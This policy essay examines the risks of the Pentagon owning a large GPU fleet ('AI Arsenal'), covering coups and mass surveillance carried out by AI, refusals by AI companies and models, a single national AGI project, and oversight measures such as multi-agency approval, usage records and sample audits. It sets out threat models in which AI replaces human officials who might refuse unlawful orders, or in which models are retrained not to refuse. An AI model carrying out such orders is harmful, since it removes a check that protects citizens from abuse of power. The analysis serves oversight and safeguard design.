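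| Congress | Can withhold money | Can withhold money, but installed GPUs need less of it |
| Courts | Can rule a use illegal | Can rule a use illegal |

If the government owned the compute, a cloud company could no longer refuse to provide it, and a developer's refusal would carry less weight. Officials could still refuse orders, and their refusals are probably more important. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and so did his deputy. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals caused such an outcry that Nixon had to accept a new prosecutor and resigned within ten months. If an AI system had drafted and sent the dismissal letter, there would have been no resignations to cause that outcry.

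The government is already trying to stop companies from refusing military uses of their AI, without owning the compute itself. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year but must report them to two presidential advisers, though the public text does not require them to tell Congress.

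This rule makes military sense because a commander cannot rely on software that a supplier might switch off during a battle. It is also fair to ask why unelected company executives should decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. A company's refusal was never a very strong check. When Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's "any lawful use" term, other suppliers took the work.

### How well the argument fits Pentagon compute

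Rulers usually need broad cooperation, but Davidson and colleagues note that some coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A plotter may therefore need to replace far fewer people than the whole army. GPUs alone can't replace soldiers. That would take a large force of autonomous weapons under a single command, which AI Arsenal would not buy. But AI Arsenal might run the battle-management software that directs such weapons, so the command structure matters. Davidson and colleagues recommend that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

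AI Arsenal could more easily replace the people who read, sort and investigate. If a government had access to 5,000 words a day of messages and records for each of 260 million American adults, and one GPU could read 10,000 words a second, reading everything would take about 1,500 GPUs, or 0.6 per cent of AI Arsenal. The word count and reading speed are invented, but even if the GPUs were ten times slower, the job would take only 6 per cent of the fleet. The government would still need legal access to the data and officials willing to use it. Davidson and colleagues point out that governments often have legal powers they rarely exercise because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour could let a leader enforce minor laws mainly against opponents.

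A leader would also need the AI to obey. The Pentagon uses models from several companies, which train them to refuse some requests, so one model might follow an improper order that another refuses. That protection would weaken if a single model ran everything or if officials retrained the models not to refuse. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, military robots learn to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear instruction on what to do when the two conflict.

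The White House partly addresses this by defining the chain of command as authority exercised "to accomplish a lawful objective". But an AI system may not have enough information to tell whether an objective is lawful. A soldier has the same difficulty but can ask colleagues, check the news or stall.

The fear of exclusive access fits AI Arsenal least well, at least in hardware. At the end of 2025, Google alone had about eight times as much compute as AI Arsenal would have. Grogan worries instead about secret models, and predicts a permanent split between commercial AI and classified AI that the public can't see or measure. So far, classified AI has usually been behind, because new commercial models take months to be approved for secret networks. That could change if the best developers began giving their strongest models only to the government.

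In the next few years, a gradual expansion of surveillance and selective enforcement is a more realistic danger than a coup by robots. A government would not need a huge fleet of GPUs for this, and it could rent the ones it used.

### One national project or several

A more extreme form of public control would merge the leading AI companies' work into a single national project. Hadshar and Davidson examined this idea in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Their comparison of one project with several focuses on rivalry, security and power.

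A single government project would end the race between Western companies, which might otherwise neglect safety to get ahead. But companies also compete to look responsible, and regulators could restrain the worst of the racing. The effect on rivalry with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western compute should speed up AI development and lengthen the American lead, which would leave more time for caution later. But it might also prompt China to pool its own compute, and a government project could be slower and less inventive than several companies.

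A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the state with security. It would also be a much more attractive target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more buildings and employees to protect than the separate companies did. The paper concludes that it is unclear which effect would be larger.

They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No rival would have the expertise to expose its misconduct or an incentive to sell the public something better. The project would also work more closely with the government, since there is only one president and a limited number of senior officials. Its designers could require it to let many companies sell access to its models, but those rules would be a matter of policy, and a powerful project might persuade the government to drop them more easily than it could get competitors abolished.

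Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralisation is probably harmful on balance, but stress their uncertainty. Their caution seems right, because the answer depends on whether misuse by one powerful project is a bigger danger than a careless race between several. Forethought has since considered a third option, sharing control among countries, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). This would make it harder for one leader to misuse the project, but the countries would first have to agree on who controls it.

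AI Arsenal would add one more large owner of compute and leave the others in place, which makes it very different from a merger of the companies. The concern about a single project would become relevant if the government later requisitioned most private compute or made every agency depend on one model.

### The case for public ownership

Companies concentrate power too, since a few of them hold most of the world's AI compute. Davidson and colleagues consider the chief executives of these companies among the people most likely to misuse it. Shareholders and boards can restrain an executive, but some founders control the shareholder votes, and the public has no vote. A president, by contrast, faces elections, courts, a legislature and a two-term limit.

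Public compute could also help the government supervise AI companies. Officials who want to test a powerful model thoroughly need GPUs and people who know how to use them. If they have to rent the GPUs from the company whose model they are testing, or from one of its investors, the results will be less convincing.

The weakness in the case for public ownership is that a state has police, prisons and an army. A company that wanted to seize power would have to win over or deceive the people who run them, while a president already commands them. Compute therefore adds to a state's power in a way that it doesn't add to a search company's. The courts and the legislature have to be strong enough to check that power, and the case for public ownership depends heavily on whether they can see what the machines are doing.

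Government-owned compute would also pass to later administrations. GPUs that the Pentagon installed in 2028 would still be running in 2032, under the administration that takes office in January 2029. Supporters of the current administration therefore have as much reason as its critics to want limits that would bind the next one.

### Congress's control of money

The most effective check so far has been that Congress has not funded AI Arsenal, so there is nothing to misuse. The Pentagon could not easily fund it by shifting money from other programmes. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats note that the House spending bill caps the Pentagon's general authority to transfer funds at $3 billion. That is about a tenth of AI Arsenal's cost. Appropriations laws also normally forbid such transfers for anything Congress has specifically refused to fund.

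Mandatory funding would weaken this check, because it does not come up for renewal each year. Most of the defence money in the 2025 reconciliation law stays available until September 2029. If Congress made the AI money available for as long, the Pentagon could pay for several years of operation before it had to ask the appropriators for more. At the earlier estimate of $4,000 per GPU, running 253,000 GPUs would cost about $1 billion a year, and the request includes $12.3 billion for operations.

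Annual funding, which the Senate Appropriations Committee prefers, would require officials to explain every year how they used the machines. This oversight would work best if Congress paid for the buildings in one sum and for the electricity and staff annually.

### Committees and inspectors

Several congressional committees could question the Pentagon about its compute, and they have ways to insist on an answer. For example, the Senate's version of this year's defence policy bill would restrict some officials' travel until they met set objectives, according to Field. But the Pentagon plans data centres that serve the whole federal government, and these would fall under many committees, each of which might see only its own part. Congress would need one committee, or a joint group from several, to examine how all the data centres are used.

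Secrecy makes congressional oversight harder. Members of Congress can read classified material, but most of their staff can't see the most restricted programmes. For some of these, the Pentagon briefs only the senior member of each party on the relevant committees. The White House also ordered a classified annex to its June memorandum. A few members with too little time and no engineers would struggle to judge whether a large GPU cluster was being used as officials said.

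The Pentagon's inspector general investigates waste and abuse, with a staff of auditors and a legal right to the department's records. The House's defence spending bill would give the office $506 million, $11.3 million less than in 2026, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. That is about 50 cents for every $1,000 in the bill. The secretary of defence can stop an investigation that touches on intelligence or sensitive operations, but must explain the decision to Congress.

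Inspectors general also depend on the president to keep their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

The Pentagon has never passed a full financial audit. In *FY27 NDAA*, a summary of the defence policy bill, the House Armed Services Committee promises new powers to achieve this within 24 months. If auditors can't confirm what equipment the department owns, they will find it harder to establish how the department uses it.

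Using a contractor to run the compute has mixed effects on accountability. A contractor may treat its records as trade secrets, and the public generally has a weaker right to see them than to see an agency's files. It can also be unclear who is responsible when officials set the task and a company runs it. But a contractor's employees don't depend on a general for promotion, and federal law protects most of them if they report abuse to Congress or an inspector. The Pentagon could remove much of the disadvantage by writing a right of inspection into the contract.

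### Surveillance law and the June memorandum

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order before the government can target someone inside the United States for electronic surveillance. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids the armed forces from enforcing domestic law unless Congress has made an exception, as it has for insurrections.

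These laws mainly govern how officials collect information and who carries out an arrest, and do much less to limit how thoroughly a computer may search data the government already holds. Agencies have bought location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant. A bill to stop this passed the House in April 2024 but did not become law in that Congress. Another law generally lets the military lend equipment to civilian police. That equipment might include GPUs, even where soldiers could not take part in the investigation.

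Getting a case into court can also be hard. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government was likely to intercept their communications. People who do not know that an AI system has searched their records would face the same obstacle.

The White House's June memorandum forbids national security agencies to use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". It holds commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. The ban on unlawful surveillance adds little, because such surveillance was already unlawful. The memorandum also expressly creates no enforceable rights, so a person wronged by an agency can't rely on it in court.

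The memorandum strongly pushes agencies to move quickly. It gave them 90 days to produce a plan for more high-security computing and 120 days to speed up the purchase of new models. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes this as a change from governance first to adoption first. EPIC, an American privacy group, complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. That is a little harsh, since agencies must also issue a new policy on governing AI, with reporting requirements.

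A better criticism is that presidential rules don't last. The memorandum replaced one that President Biden had signed less than 20 months earlier. Trump also cancelled Biden's guidance, which listed prohibited uses and required agencies to keep inventories of their riskiest AI systems.

### Allocation by several agencies

One proposed safeguard is to require several agencies to approve any very large use of the compute. Sastry and colleagues discuss a technical version in which chips would start a job only after several parties had signed it digitally. They compare it to the locks on American nuclear weapons, which also require more than one authorised person. They call the idea speculative and warn that giving many parties a veto can block useful work as well as dangerous work.

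For the Pentagon, a board could set each command's yearly share of the compute and approve only unusual requests, such as training a new model or using more than a tenth of the fleet. In an emergency, commanders would need freedom to act before getting approval and explain within a few days. The main weakness is that the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the spy agencies all answer to the same president, so a board would protect against an ambitious general or agency head better than against the White House, unless Congress appointed some of the board's members.

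Nobody has set up such a board. The June memorandum requires several agencies to plan computing resources together, but it does not let one agency block another's use of those resources.

### Published totals

The Pentagon could publish how many GPUs it owns, how much electricity they use, and what share goes to each broad purpose. Outsiders could then see if military compute grew much faster than the stated need for it. Publishing a national total a year late, without locations, would give little away to rivals, because foreign governments have satellites and private researchers already use satellite images to estimate the size of data centres.

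The US government could surely disclose how many GPUs it has. Federal law has required it to publish the total intelligence budget every year since 2007, and in 2024 it disclosed that it had 3,748 nuclear warheads. No law yet requires it to disclose its GPU count, and the quantity column in the AI Arsenal request is blank.

### Usage records for inspectors

Total compute does not show what the machines are doing. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects disclose who uses AI, for what, and with how much compute, at least to trusted outsiders. A military cluster could record each job's user, purpose, model and GPU hours, along with the legal authority for any data about Americans. An inspector would not usually need to read the data itself.

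Inspectors could check a large system by sampling. If 1 per cent of jobs were improper, a random sample of 300 would include at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

At an hour per job, one inspector could review the sample in about eight weeks. If only 0.1 per cent of jobs were improper, the chance of finding one would fall to 26 per cent, and inspectors would need to review about 3,000 jobs to raise it back to 95 per cent. The calculation assumes that the records are accurate and that inspectors can recognise an improper job, so they would need some engineers of their own.

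This looks like the most practical of the safeguards. The Pentagon needs much the same records to find idle GPUs, so the extra cost would be small. Inspectors already have a general right to see the department's records, but no specific law appears to require the department to keep these.

### Limits on domestic use

Congress could forbid the armed forces to use their compute to search large collections of Americans' data without a court order. The ban would need exceptions for cases such as personnel files and attacks on military networks. Congress could apply the same rule when the Pentagon lends GPUs to another agency. It could forbid any use of the compute to benefit a party or candidate, which Davidson and colleagues also propose.

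A legal limit would directly address the most plausible danger, and it would apply equally to GPUs the Pentagon rents. But it relies on people to discover and report violations, so it would work much better alongside usage records. The older surveillance laws are in force, but Congress has not passed a rule written for military AI compute.

The annual defence policy bill would be the natural place for a provision on who commands the compute, since the U.S. House of Representatives text includes the yearly law on the intelligence agencies. The bill was not yet law on 8 December because the two chambers still had differences to settle, according to Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026).

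### A reserved civilian share

Congress could also reserve part of the fleet for universities and other civilian users. This would spread the benefits of public spending, but it would be a weak defence against abuse. Researchers in an unclassified building could not see what happened in the classified ones, and the Pentagon could take their GPUs back in a crisis. To make civilian users independent, Congress would have to put another agency in charge of their share and fund it separately. The National Science Foundation has run a pilot programme since 2024 that gives researchers access to government and donated computing, but no law reserves a share of the Pentagon's computing for civilians.

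A much smaller share could do more good if overseers controlled it. One per cent of AI Arsenal would be about 2,500 GPUs. Congress's auditors and the inspectors general could use them to test the Pentagon's models and search its usage records without asking the Pentagon for computing time.
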